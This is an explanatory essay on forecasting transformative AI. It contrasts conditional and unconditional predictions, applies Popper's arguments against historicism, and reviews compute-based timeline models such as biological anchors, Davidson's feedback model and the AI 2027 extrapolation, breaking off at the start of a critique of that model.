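# Forecasting transformative AI: conditional scenarios and unconditional predictions

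## What is being forecast, and the two forms a forecast can take

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Estimates of when it might arrive come from surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets, projections of growth in computing power, and trends in AI capabilities. Some of these forecasts give a date or a probability without conditions. Others estimate only what would follow if something else happened first, such as how well a model would perform if its developer trained it with ten times the computing power, or how much more a firm would produce if its staff used the model.

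Researchers can test many of these "if" claims within months, but they must wait until the 2040s to test a forecast that gives a date in that decade. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that tested "if" claims could be combined to predict a date only in unusual systems, those that outside events do not disturb, that keep to the same rules and that repeat themselves.

In the 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. This forecast is unconditional. For a conditional forecast, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists how fast the US economy would grow if AI systems surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median answer was 3.5% a year in 2045–2049, with a typical range (10th to 90th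 percentile) of 1% to 7%.

Growth of 9% in the late 2040s would count heavily against the economists' answer, but only if AI had reached the stated level by 2030. The economists gave that condition an average chance of 14%, so by their own estimate the answer will probably never be tested. Karnofsky's forecast has no condition, so it can be checked once 2060 ends. If transformative AI had not arrived by then, a flat claim that it would arrive by 2060 would be false. His 50% forecast would not be false, because it allows for either result, and the miss would count only somewhat against it. Judging a probability properly requires many similar forecasts whose results are known.

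### Capability, deployment and a changed society

Transformative AI can "arrive" in three senses: a system shows a capability, in a test or inside the company that built it; firms and public bodies put such systems to regular work; or output, jobs or the balance of power between states change enough to measure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate these stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, and note that computer scientists typically forecast the capability and economists the resulting transformation. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 could therefore both be right.

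Nobody knows how long the gaps between these events will be. When American manufacturers switched to electric power, productivity across the sector lagged the first adoption by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Deployment is already far along inside the AI companies. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's merged code, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures cover deployment at two unusual firms and don't measure the quality of the work or its effect on the wider economy.

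Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society. Forecasters often make this definition measurable by requiring something like a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, but the dates they publish are usually for when AI will reach a certain capability. Karnofsky, for example, forecasts when AI will be able to automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which he expects would bring a qualitatively different future.

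Karger's economists did not expect capability alone to have effects on that scale. Even if autonomous AI researchers compressed years of research into months or days, their median forecast for growth was 3.5%, below the 4.06% that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. They pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports growth of 15% a year in a model where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Some of the gap surely comes from the method, since Karger's figure is a judgement and Korinek's is the output of a model. But the conditions also differ. The instructions in Karger's survey said that its scenarios described what AI could do and left adoption open, whereas Korinek and colleagues assume that AI is already doing the work.

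The forecast date can depend heavily on how the target is defined. The best-known example is a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date, the year by which the pooled forecast gives even odds, was 2047. Others answered a question about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median was 2116.

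Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Taken literally, the two targets are nearly identical, because a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at jobs, which are bundles of tasks. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Respondents may have considered adoption in the occupation question despite the instruction, or thought more about physical work. Their answers may also have shifted because they had just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. The survey does not show whether the gap reflects a real difference in what people had in mind or only the effect of wording.

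The gap between tasks and occupations persisted in the next round of the survey, which went out in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that round, gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis from the organisation that runs the series, covers tasks and occupations together and gives a range instead of a single median, with a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

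Even a small change in the threshold can change a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and the same odds for 99% of tasks within 50 years.

### Conditional predictions, unconditional forecasts and scenarios

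A conditional prediction is a claim of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". An unconditional prediction is a claim that Y will happen, or that it will happen by some date with some probability. A scenario is a detailed course of events that follows from stated assumptions, and it may or may not have a probability. Karger's survey attached probabilities to three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Korinek and colleagues use their scenarios to illustrate a model. In their "modest" case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, and in their "extreme" case, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

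Some predictions that are quoted as unconditional are in fact conditional. Grace and colleagues asked for the 2047 date on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but the date circulates without that condition. A war or a collapse in funding that halted research would therefore not refute it. The occupation question did not include this assumption, which may be another reason for the 69-year gap. Dates extrapolated from recent trends are also conditional, because they assume that those trends continue. For example, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

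Three technical terms come up constantly in forecasts of this sort.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the computing power ("compute"), data or parameters used to train it. It is a conditional prediction of roughly how much error a model would have if trained with a given amount of compute, whether or not anyone ever pays for that compute.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses four times as much compute as before, and its new algorithms need only half as much to reach the same result, effective compute has grown eightfold.

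A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model runs.

### From conditional predictions to a date

Probability theory links the two forms by a simple rule, the law of total probability. Let Y be the milestone and t the date. List conditions C₁, C₂ and so on that are exclusive (no two can hold together) and exhaustive (one of them must hold). Then

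P(Y by t) = Σᵢ P(Y by t | Cᵢ) × P(Cᵢ)

The unconditional chance of the milestone is the sum of its chances under each condition, each multiplied by the chance of that condition as a weight.

Suppose AI development up to some date can go in three ways: no slowdown, a moderate slowdown, or a halt. Suppose too that good evidence supports estimates of 60%, 25% and 2% for the chance of the milestone in these three cases, respectively. Two forecasters, Ann and Ben, accept all three estimates and disagree only about how likely each case is.

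| Condition | Chance of milestone under it | Ann's weight | Ann's product | Ben's weight | Ben's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 60% | 50% | 30.0% | 30% | 18.0% |
| Moderate slowdown | 25% | 35% | 8.75% | 45% | 11.25% |
| Halt | 2% | 15% | 0.3% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Total | | 100% | about 39% | 100% | about 30% |

Ann and Ben agree on everything they could have learned from an experiment, but their forecasts still differ by nine percentage points. Without information about the weights, the three conditional predictions only narrow the forecast to between 2% and 60%. Better experiments on what happens without a slowdown would make the 60% estimate more precise, but they would not bring Ann and Ben any closer to agreeing on whether a slowdown is coming.

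The weights given to the conditions are themselves unconditional forecasts. A forecaster can break them down further, for example by asking how likely a slowdown is if a serious accident occurs, but must then estimate the chance of the accident. However many times this is repeated, at least one probability has to be estimated without an "if". The list of conditions also has to be complete, and a forecaster cannot give a weight to a possibility they have not thought of.

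In his essay, Karnofsky gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it does, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon cease to be the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of at least about 17% that all three happen. He also cites a report that bases its forecast on little more than how long people have worked on AI and how much effort they have put in. Its best estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2100 is 20%. With that figure in place of two thirds, the chance of all three is at least 5%.

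A tested effect may also be the wrong quantity to put into the formula. An experiment on a deployed model measures what the model changes while other things stay equal, whereas P(Y by t | Cᵢ) reflects everything that tends to accompany the condition. For example, a war over chip factories and a treaty could delay AI research by the same number of years but would leave the world in quite different states. Karger and colleagues caution that the difference between their forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress is not a clean estimate of what AI would cause, because those worlds probably differ in more than their AI.

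Their survey is unusual because it collected every part of the formula. Economists gave slow progress an average weight of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Their median forecast for growth in 2045–2049 was 2.5% unconditionally and 3.5% under rapid progress. The published medians need not add up exactly, but the researchers went back to respondents whose conditional and unconditional answers contradicted each other. The weights help explain why the overall forecast looks so ordinary, because an extra percentage point of growth, at a weight of 14%, adds only about a seventh of a point to an average.

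Disagreement about the economic future can come from either part of the formula, or both. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement came mainly from the conditional part, their beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from their beliefs about how fast AI would progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the reverse when it compared US workers with staff at Anthropic, where the researchers themselves work, so the staff are not a neutral sample. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, against 5% of US workers. But both groups drew a very similar link between AI doing their own job and unemployment in general. They largely agreed on the conditional claim and disagreed about whether its condition would come true.

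## Popper's case against deriving long-range forecasts from conditional predictions

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science, attacked what he called historicism, the view that social scientists should aim to predict the course of history and can do so by finding the laws or trends behind past events. His main example was Marxism, whose founders foretold the end of capitalism. He argued that nobody could derive such forecasts from tested science in the way that astronomers derive the date of an eclipse. He also argued that the course of history depends on discoveries, which nobody can know about before they are made.

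### How astronomers arrive at the date of an eclipse

In his lecture "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", Popper argued that success in predicting eclipses gives no reason to expect success in predicting revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he reasoned that most predictions in natural science have the conditional form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". A chemist can predict what will happen if someone heats a sealed flask, but she cannot use chemistry to predict whether anyone will heat it.

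Popper called a claim without the "if" an unconditional prophecy. He did not use the word as an insult, and Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, the book that contains the lecture, gives eclipses as an example of prophecy that is perfectly scientific. To make one, an astronomer combines two kinds of statement:

1. If the Sun, Earth and Moon have certain positions and speeds today, there will be an eclipse on a certain date. (This follows from the laws of motion and gravitation.)
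2. They do have those positions and speeds today.
3. Therefore there will be an eclipse on that date.

This pattern of reasoning is valid for any subject, but the difficulty is in establishing the second statement for a distant date. An astronomer has to establish the conditions only once, because nothing important interferes with the Sun, Earth and Moon afterwards and the laws determine each day's positions from those of the day before. Someone forecasting a society has to establish the conditions again for every stage, because new influences keep arriving, so a statement about the conditions in 2040 is itself a forecast.

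Popper concluded that long-term prophecies can be derived from conditional predictions only in systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". A system is isolated if nothing outside it disturbs it, stationary if it keeps working in the same way, and recurrent if it repeats the same course. The solar system comes close to meeting all three conditions, since empty space separates it from other stars and its planets repeat their orbits. Popper thought such systems were very rare in nature and said that modern society was "surely not one of them". He therefore held that historicists could not have derived their prophecies from conditional predictions.

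Even the solar system was less isolated than astronomers had assumed in their models. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each assumed that Newton's laws were correct and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. Johann Galle then found Neptune there. Newton's laws were precise enough for astronomers to detect a small error and trace it to its source. An economist whose growth forecast is wrong by one percentage point has no comparable way to trace the cause.

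According to the Stanford entry, Popper also claimed that every historical event is unique and that this makes unconditional prophecy about history impossible in principle. But this argument would also rule out predicting eclipses, since every eclipse is unique if described in enough detail. Events need to be alike only in the respects that a law mentions. The philosopher Daniel Little gives a better reason for doubt in *Revisiting Popper* (2009). He describes societies as loose and changeable compounds of actions, structures and causal mechanisms, not governed by a set of laws. If he is right, a historical forecaster lacks both the first and the second statement in the astronomer's argument.

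Some of Marx's defenders disagree with Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Richard Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable. This is a fair criticism of Popper's strongest claims, but it does not help forecasters much, because they need an actual law to derive a date.

### Laws and trends

Popper thought historicists had mistaken trends for laws. A law applies wherever its conditions hold, whereas a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and can stop or reverse when the conditions that produced it change. For example, "The world's population grew throughout the twentieth century" will stay true whatever happens in the twenty-first, so it implies nothing about what will happen then.

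Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to know about, but he argued that a trend needs an explanation. A forecaster who knows why the population is growing can say that it will keep growing for as long as those causes persist, which is an ordinary conditional prediction. Popper thought historicists were mistaken to treat a trend as though it would continue under any conditions. He called this a failure of imagination, because they could not imagine the conditions behind their favourite trend changing.

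Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, gives the example of a child who grows one foot in its first year and reaches two feet in its second. If the trend continued, the child would be fifty feet tall at age fifty. His other example is Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich forecast famines in the 1970s by assuming that the population would keep growing exponentially and that no technological or social progress would make up for it.

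The difference between a law and a trend is less clear for the regularities that AI forecasters use. A scaling law is conditional, like a law of nature. But researchers fit it to a limited range of models, and only further tests can show whether it holds outside that range. Annual growth in compute is plainly a trend, because it depends on investors, chip factories and electricity. To get a date from a scaling law, a forecaster has to combine it with such a trend, so the date is no more secure than the trend.

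### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Popper added his argument about knowledge in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Masrani quotes it in full, and its five steps are roughly these:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
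4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that corresponds to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

Popper regarded the second step as decisive. The simple argument for it is that anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. In *The Open Universe*, he developed a stricter version using a technique he credited to the mathematician Alan Turing. It holds that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, because it would have to finish a piece of work before it had finished it. Popper thought the same was true of a whole society of scientists.

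The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, gave an example in *Against Bayesianism*, a conversation with Walker. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be a source of energy. If the forecaster had somehow been told about nuclear power, Deutsch said, they might have concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere, since the world would need much less fossil fuel after about 1950. That would also have been wrong, because an environmental movement later turned people against nuclear energy.

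Popper himself wrote that the argument was compatible with testing economic theories by predicting what would happen under certain conditions, and that it applied to history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. Some of his followers go further. The podcaster Brett Hall, for example, claimed that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani replies in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* that if every such prediction had to be wrong, people could get correct ones by reversing them. Someone who expects an angry landlord after missing the rent would only have to predict a calm one. Some predictions about people must therefore be right, although nobody knows which until they check. Petrusek (1991), in *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, allows much less than Masrani, holding that only the everyday, repetitive routines of social life are predictable.

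The second step is much more convincing about the content of a discovery than about whether or when someone will make it. A mathematician who cannot yet prove a theorem may still have good reason to think somebody will prove it within ten years. Forecasters can already describe transformative AI, though nobody has built it, whereas people in 1900 had no idea of nuclear power.

The strength of the argument against a date for transformative AI therefore depends on what is still missing. If existing methods and more compute are enough, the forecast needs few new discoveries. If researchers still need an idea that nobody has had, there is no scientific way to work out what it is and little basis for estimating when it will come. Forecasters disagree about which is true. Even if existing methods are enough, the second half of Deutsch's example still applies, because someone who correctly foresees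 a technology can be quite wrong about what society will do with it.

Social scientists face this problem in every field that new technology affects. Rosenberg draws on Popper's work to discuss it in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*.

### The three conditions for a forecast that gives a probability

Popper's lecture is about deriving the claim that something *will* happen. Most AI forecasters claim only that something has a certain chance of happening by a certain date, so weaker versions of his three conditions are enough for them.

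| Condition | To derive a definite outcome | To derive a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Nothing outside the model affects the outcome | Outside disturbances are small, or the forecaster knows roughly how common and how large they are |
| Stationarity | The relationships in the model never change | The relationships stay the same, or change by a rule that stays the same |
| Recurrence | The system repeats its whole course | Similar cases come round often enough for the forecaster to estimate error rates |

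Weather forecasting shows that a system does not have to be strictly isolated to be forecast usefully. Sunlight, the sea and air from elsewhere all affect the atmosphere over any country, yet meteorologists can forecast it several days ahead. They measure much of what is coming in and restart their calculations from new observations several times a day.

The weaker version of isolation is harder to do without. If a forecaster cannot estimate how often wars or financial crises interrupt research, or how much damage they do, she can give a probability only by assuming that none happens, which makes the forecast conditional again. She could add wars to her model, but then she would need to know what causes them, and factors outside the larger model could still affect the outcome.

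Stationarity requires that the laws by which a system changes stay the same. A space probe's speed and direction change throughout its flight, but engineers can still calculate its path years ahead because the laws governing its motion are constant. Any forecast based on evidence needs some constancy of this kind. If the relationships could change at any time and in any way, records of the past would be no guide to the future.

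The probe also shows that an event doesn't have to recur for a forecast of it to be derived. Engineers can calculate a path that no spacecraft has flown before and none will fly again. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, mentions another case in *Rational Prediction* (1981). Before physicists started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago, they had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction, with no earlier reactor to learn from. Astronomers also predict that two of Uranus's moons, Desdemona and Cressida, will collide in about a million years. Masrani cites this to show what physical laws make possible, but it is also a long-range forecast of an event that can happen only once.

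The behaviour of the parts did recur in these cases. Physicists had tested the laws of motion on many falling bodies and planets before anyone launched a probe, and they knew how to combine the parts, since the forces on a spacecraft add up. Someone who forecasts transformative AI may have well-tested predictions about compute, research and how firms adopt new tools. But no one has tested a rule for combining those predictions as physicists have tested the addition of forces.

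A forecast can be checked only if the system as a whole repeats its course. When a meteorologist gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about thirty of them. If it rains on sixty, something is wrong with the method, even if nobody can say which part. A one-off forecast can't be checked this way, so errors from whatever the model left out may go unnoticed. Repetition is also evidence about the other two conditions, because a system that has followed the same course many times has probably not suffered large disturbances or changed the way it works.

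A system could meet all three conditions and still be hard to forecast. The physical laws of the atmosphere do not change, but small errors in measuring today's weather grow from day to day. A forecast for a particular day more than about two weeks ahead is little better than the seasonal average. Eclipses can be predicted centuries ahead partly because errors in measuring the Moon's position grow slowly.

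### Why shorter forecasts are easier

The less time a forecast covers, the less time there is for something to interfere or for a relationship to break down. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose good evidence gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving within the forecast period for as long as certain relationships hold, such as the one between compute and performance. Suppose too that these relationships have a 5% chance of breaking down in any year, and that nobody can say what the milestone's chance would be if they did. The chance that they last for T years is

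h = 0.95ᵀ

The overall chance of the milestone is then between 0.8h, if a breakdown makes it impossible, and 0.8h + (1 − h), if a breakdown makes it certain.

| Forecast period | Chance that the relationships last | Overall chance of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90% | between 72% and 82% |
| 10 years | 60% | between 48% and 88% |
| 30 years | 21% | between 17% and 96% |

The conditional prediction is equally good in all three rows, but it nearly determines the forecast over two years and barely constrains it over thirty. Popper's claim about long-term prophecy is therefore largely right even for probabilistic forecasts, though the calculation shows no point at which forecasting becomes impossible.

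A forecaster may have sensible reasons for picking a single figure between 17% and 96%, but that choice is a judgement she adds to the tested prediction. The 5% also needs a basis. The best one would be a record of how often similar relationships have broken down in the past, which again requires recurrence.

### Critics who apply Popper to AI

In *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), Perone applied Popper's criticism to AI futurism. His main example is Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), who predicted that humans would transcend the limits of their biological bodies and brains. Perone compares the "exponential laws" of such writers with the laws of history that Popper attacked. He objects to people presenting these predictions as science, but not to the predictions themselves, which he considers relevant and worth discussing. A forecaster could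 satisfy him by saying which parts of a forecast rest on tests and which are personal opinion.

Masrani makes a stronger claim in arguing against longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. He calls the prediction that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) He thinks such predictions rest only on trends.

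His essay answers Max Daniel, who was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel had argued that predicting AI and predicting the climate in 2100 differ only in degree. People forecast both with a mixture of laws and trends, and both depend on how society, the economy and technology develop. If Popper's proof made it pointless to prepare for advanced AI, it would make it pointless to prepare for climate change too. Daniel suggested that the proof may be correct for some technical meaning of "predict" but not for the everyday meaning that matters for decisions.

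Masrani replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, and that laws, unlike trends, do not stop. This difference gives climate scientists much better conditional predictions than AI forecasters have, but it does not give them an unconditional forecast for 2100. They can use physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, but the amount of carbon dioxide depends on future policy and technology, which Popper said nobody could predict. Masrani partly concedes this later in the essay, where he draws on the statistician Nate Silver to argue that many climate predictions for eighty or a hundred years ahead are basically meaningless. Daniel's comparison therefore holds up better than Masrani allows, although it supports conditional forecasts more than it supports predictions of specific dates.

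Masrani's two essays also don't fit together well. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* he discusses two predictions by Javier Milei, an economist who had just been elected president of Argentina. Milei predicted that technological progress will lead to an economic "singularity" at some unspecified time. He also predicted how high inflation would go if the government lifted its currency controls and certain other things happened. Masrani accepts the second prediction because it specifies an event, the conditions and a time, so people can check it. But "AGI in the next 50 years" also specifies an event and a time. Although it is unconditional and there may be little evidence for it, people will be able to check it, unlike Milei's singularity prediction.

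### Whether probabilities escape the argument

Forecasters can reply that Popper ruled out certainty and detail in forecasts, but not probabilities. They are right about what his lecture strictly proves. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 is not claiming that it will arrive by then, so they can defend their forecast without deriving that claim.

Popper had already considered a vaguer form of this reply. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he described historicists who admitted they could not give exact dates for revolutions but thought the importance of their forecasts made up for the imprecision. Probabilities improve on such forecasts because people can score them, at least when there are many similar forecasts.

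Deutsch rejects the reply. Zender, in notes on Deutsch's ideas, quotes his view that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" that new knowledge will significantly affect. Zender adds that people in 1900 had never conceived of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not think of either as unlikely. This is a serious problem for any forecast built from a list of weighted conditions, because the list omits possibilities that nobody has thought of.

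Walker raises a similar point in his conversation with Deutsch. He cites the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where you can "look before you leap", and large worlds, where you have to cross each bridge when you come to it. Savage thought the standard theory of decision by probabilities made sense only in small worlds. Walker gives the macroeconomy as an example of a large world, and the future of AI is presumably another.

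Deutsch's claim is still too strong. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what any of the inventions will be. Each application depends on new knowledge, but the total may vary little from year to year. A forecaster can also leave some probability for "something not on this list", based on how often past lists proved incomplete. These methods work when there are many past cases. A single transformation of society offers few, so Deutsch's doubts apply more strongly to it than to next year's patents.

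Putting numbers on scenarios does not remove the difficulty either. Masrani thinks a longtermist paper makes the same mistake six times when it lists six scenarios for the number of future lives, ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵. An average of such figures depends almost entirely on the weight given to the largest, and no experiment determines that weight.

### Salmon's objection

Popper's theory of science makes it hard for him to explain why anyone should trust an eclipse forecast. He rejected induction, which means inferring from past cases what will happen in future ones. He held that scientists can refute a theory but can never show that it is true, or even probable. He called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived severe tests, but he insisted that corroboration was a report on the theory's past performance and could not be used to predict its future performance.

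Salmon asks what reason this leaves for relying on one theory rather than another. Any set of observations is compatible with infinitely many theories that make different predictions about tomorrow, and infinitely many remain after refutation removes some. A person who has to act must choose one, and if corroboration doesn't indicate how well a theory will predict the future, it gives no reason to choose the well-tested theory.

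Popper's colleague John Watkins answered that it is rational to choose the better-corroborated theory because there is "nothing else to go on". Salmon replied that there are plenty of other things to go on, such as tossing a coin or choosing the theory with fewer letters in it. Watkins must have meant that there is no other *rational* basis for the choice, but this assumes what he had to show. Popper answered that the best-tested theory is the one that has held up best under critical discussion, and that he knew of nothing more rational than critical discussion. Salmon thought this did not help either, since Popper had also said that the results of such discussion had no bearing on future performance. He wrote that someone could use the same reasoning to defend believing in fortune cookies, because nothing else is more rational.

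Deutsch's view implies that nobody needs the justification Salmon asks for. Deutsch told Walker that people can use knowledge without justifying it, and that scientists drop a conjecture once someone has criticised it successfully. He acknowledged that Popper still had to give a rational reason for acting on theories, but said that everything eventually makes sense once people stop asking for justification. This does not answer Salmon's question of why an idea that survived criticism yesterday is more likely to succeed tomorrow.

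The objection matters here because Popper's contrast between eclipses and revolutions depends on trusting laws more than trends. If past success is no guide to the future, an astronomer has no better grounds for predicting the date of an eclipse than a Marxist has for predicting the date of a revolution. If it is a guide, then the fact that a trend has lasted long and under many different conditions is some evidence that it will continue, and Popper was wrong to say that nobody can base a prediction on it.

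Most scientists would accept that past success is a guide to the future, but they can still agree with Popper that a forecaster should trust some regularities much more than others. Newton's laws gave accurate results for cannonballs, tides and planets over more than two centuries, and physicists know where those laws stop being accurate. A ten-year trend in AI has held in one industry, during a period of rapidly rising investment, so it is much weaker evidence about the next thirty years than about the next two.

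## The case for computing dates from models of compute and research

Modellers of AI progress know that trends can break, but they argue that anyone planning for the next few years has to assume something about those trends, and that a model makes the assumptions visible to others. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes this case at length in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. Its members write that nobody should trust their model completely, since they took only some of its inputs from data and guessed the rest. But unlike with an intuitive forecast, a reader who disagrees with one of the guesses can change it on a public website and see how far the date moves.

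Their best guess is that extrapolation also has a better record than intuition alone. They point to early forecasters who compared computers with the brain. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI for the late 2020s, which looks much more reasonable today than it did then. The record is less impressive if it includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010 and in 1999 changed the date to 2040.

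### Comparing computers with the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned this comparison into a full model in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model from several biological reference points, such as the computing power of the human brain, and gave more weight to those she found more plausible. She then projected spending on training, the price of compute and progress in algorithms, and combined these to project effective compute and estimate when a developer would have enough.

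Cotra's forecast centers on a conditional claim that an AI model trained with enough effective compute will be transformative. She assumed growth rates for effective compute, and the forecast date is the first year in which the available amount exceeds the requirement. She spread her estimate of the requirement over a wide range, which gave a probability for each year and a median of about 2050.

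A simplified calculation shows how much this date depends on the growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, puts the distance to be covered at about twelve factors of ten. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, covering that distance takes

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

Alexander reports that Cotra's growth rates came to about 3.6x a year, which gives about 22 years. Figures from the research organisation Epoch AI for 2020–2025 give 10.7x a year, or just under 12 years.

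Cotra came fairly close on spending and the price of compute. Most of the error was in algorithms. She expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200% a year. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no model can do yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. Alexander thinks image classifiers were a misleading guide because their task was easy and researchers had already made the easiest improvements on it.

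In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Modellers can fairly cite this as a success, because Crox could find the wrong number, replace it and rerun the calculation only because Cotra and her successor had written everything down. The blogger nostalgebraist had even questioned the estimate for algorithms years earlier.

But nobody has yet tested the corrected date. Alexander says it "matches the current vibes", which means only that it agrees with other forecasts. Cotra's range was also too narrow, since she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticised her for using single fixed values for key growth rates instead of ranges that change over time.

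### Models in which AI speeds up research

Cotra assumed a rate of progress in algorithms, whereas Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a model in 2023 that calculates it. He divided AI research into many tasks and assumed that AI would take them over gradually as effective compute grew. Automating some tasks adds research effort, which improves algorithms. Better algorithms raise effective compute, and AI can then automate more tasks. The simulation gives a date when AI can do all the tasks.

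Davidson needed a rule for how research effort turns into better software, and he took one from the economics of growth. In its usual form it is

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is the efficiency of software, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If R stays the same, growth slows. If AI does all the research, so that R rises in proportion to S, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

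This is a conditional prediction. Economists can estimate both exponents from the history of human research, but nobody has observed research without humans, so applying the same exponents to it is an assumption. Davidson's model also requires compute for experiments, and a shortage of it can slow progress no matter how many AI researchers there are.

According to Alexander, feedback from AI research moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project gives a date of 2040 with Davidson's original settings, and the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms.

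Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model also simulates the wider economy. Cotra had assumed how much companies would spend on compute. In GATE, investors spend more on chips and research if they expect automation to be profitable, and automation raises output, which funds more investment. With the median settings, AGI arrives in 2034 in the model. GATE and Davidson's model still base the compute requirement on comparisons with the brain, as Cotra did.

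Davidson and Epoch each replaced an assumed trend with an explanation of it, as Popper asked of anyone who relies on a trend. A forecaster can then work out what would happen if investment fell. But each explanation needs new inputs. To calculate investment, for example, a modeller has to assume how investors form expectations and how quickly firms can put new capital to use.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

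*AI 2027* based its forecast on a benchmark instead of the human brain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found that the models' time horizons were doubling at fairly regular intervals. The *AI 2027* timelines model extrapolated this trend to the point where an AI would match the best human programmers while working much faster, and added an allowance for AI speeding up research along the way. With median settings, it gave dates of 2027 to 2028.

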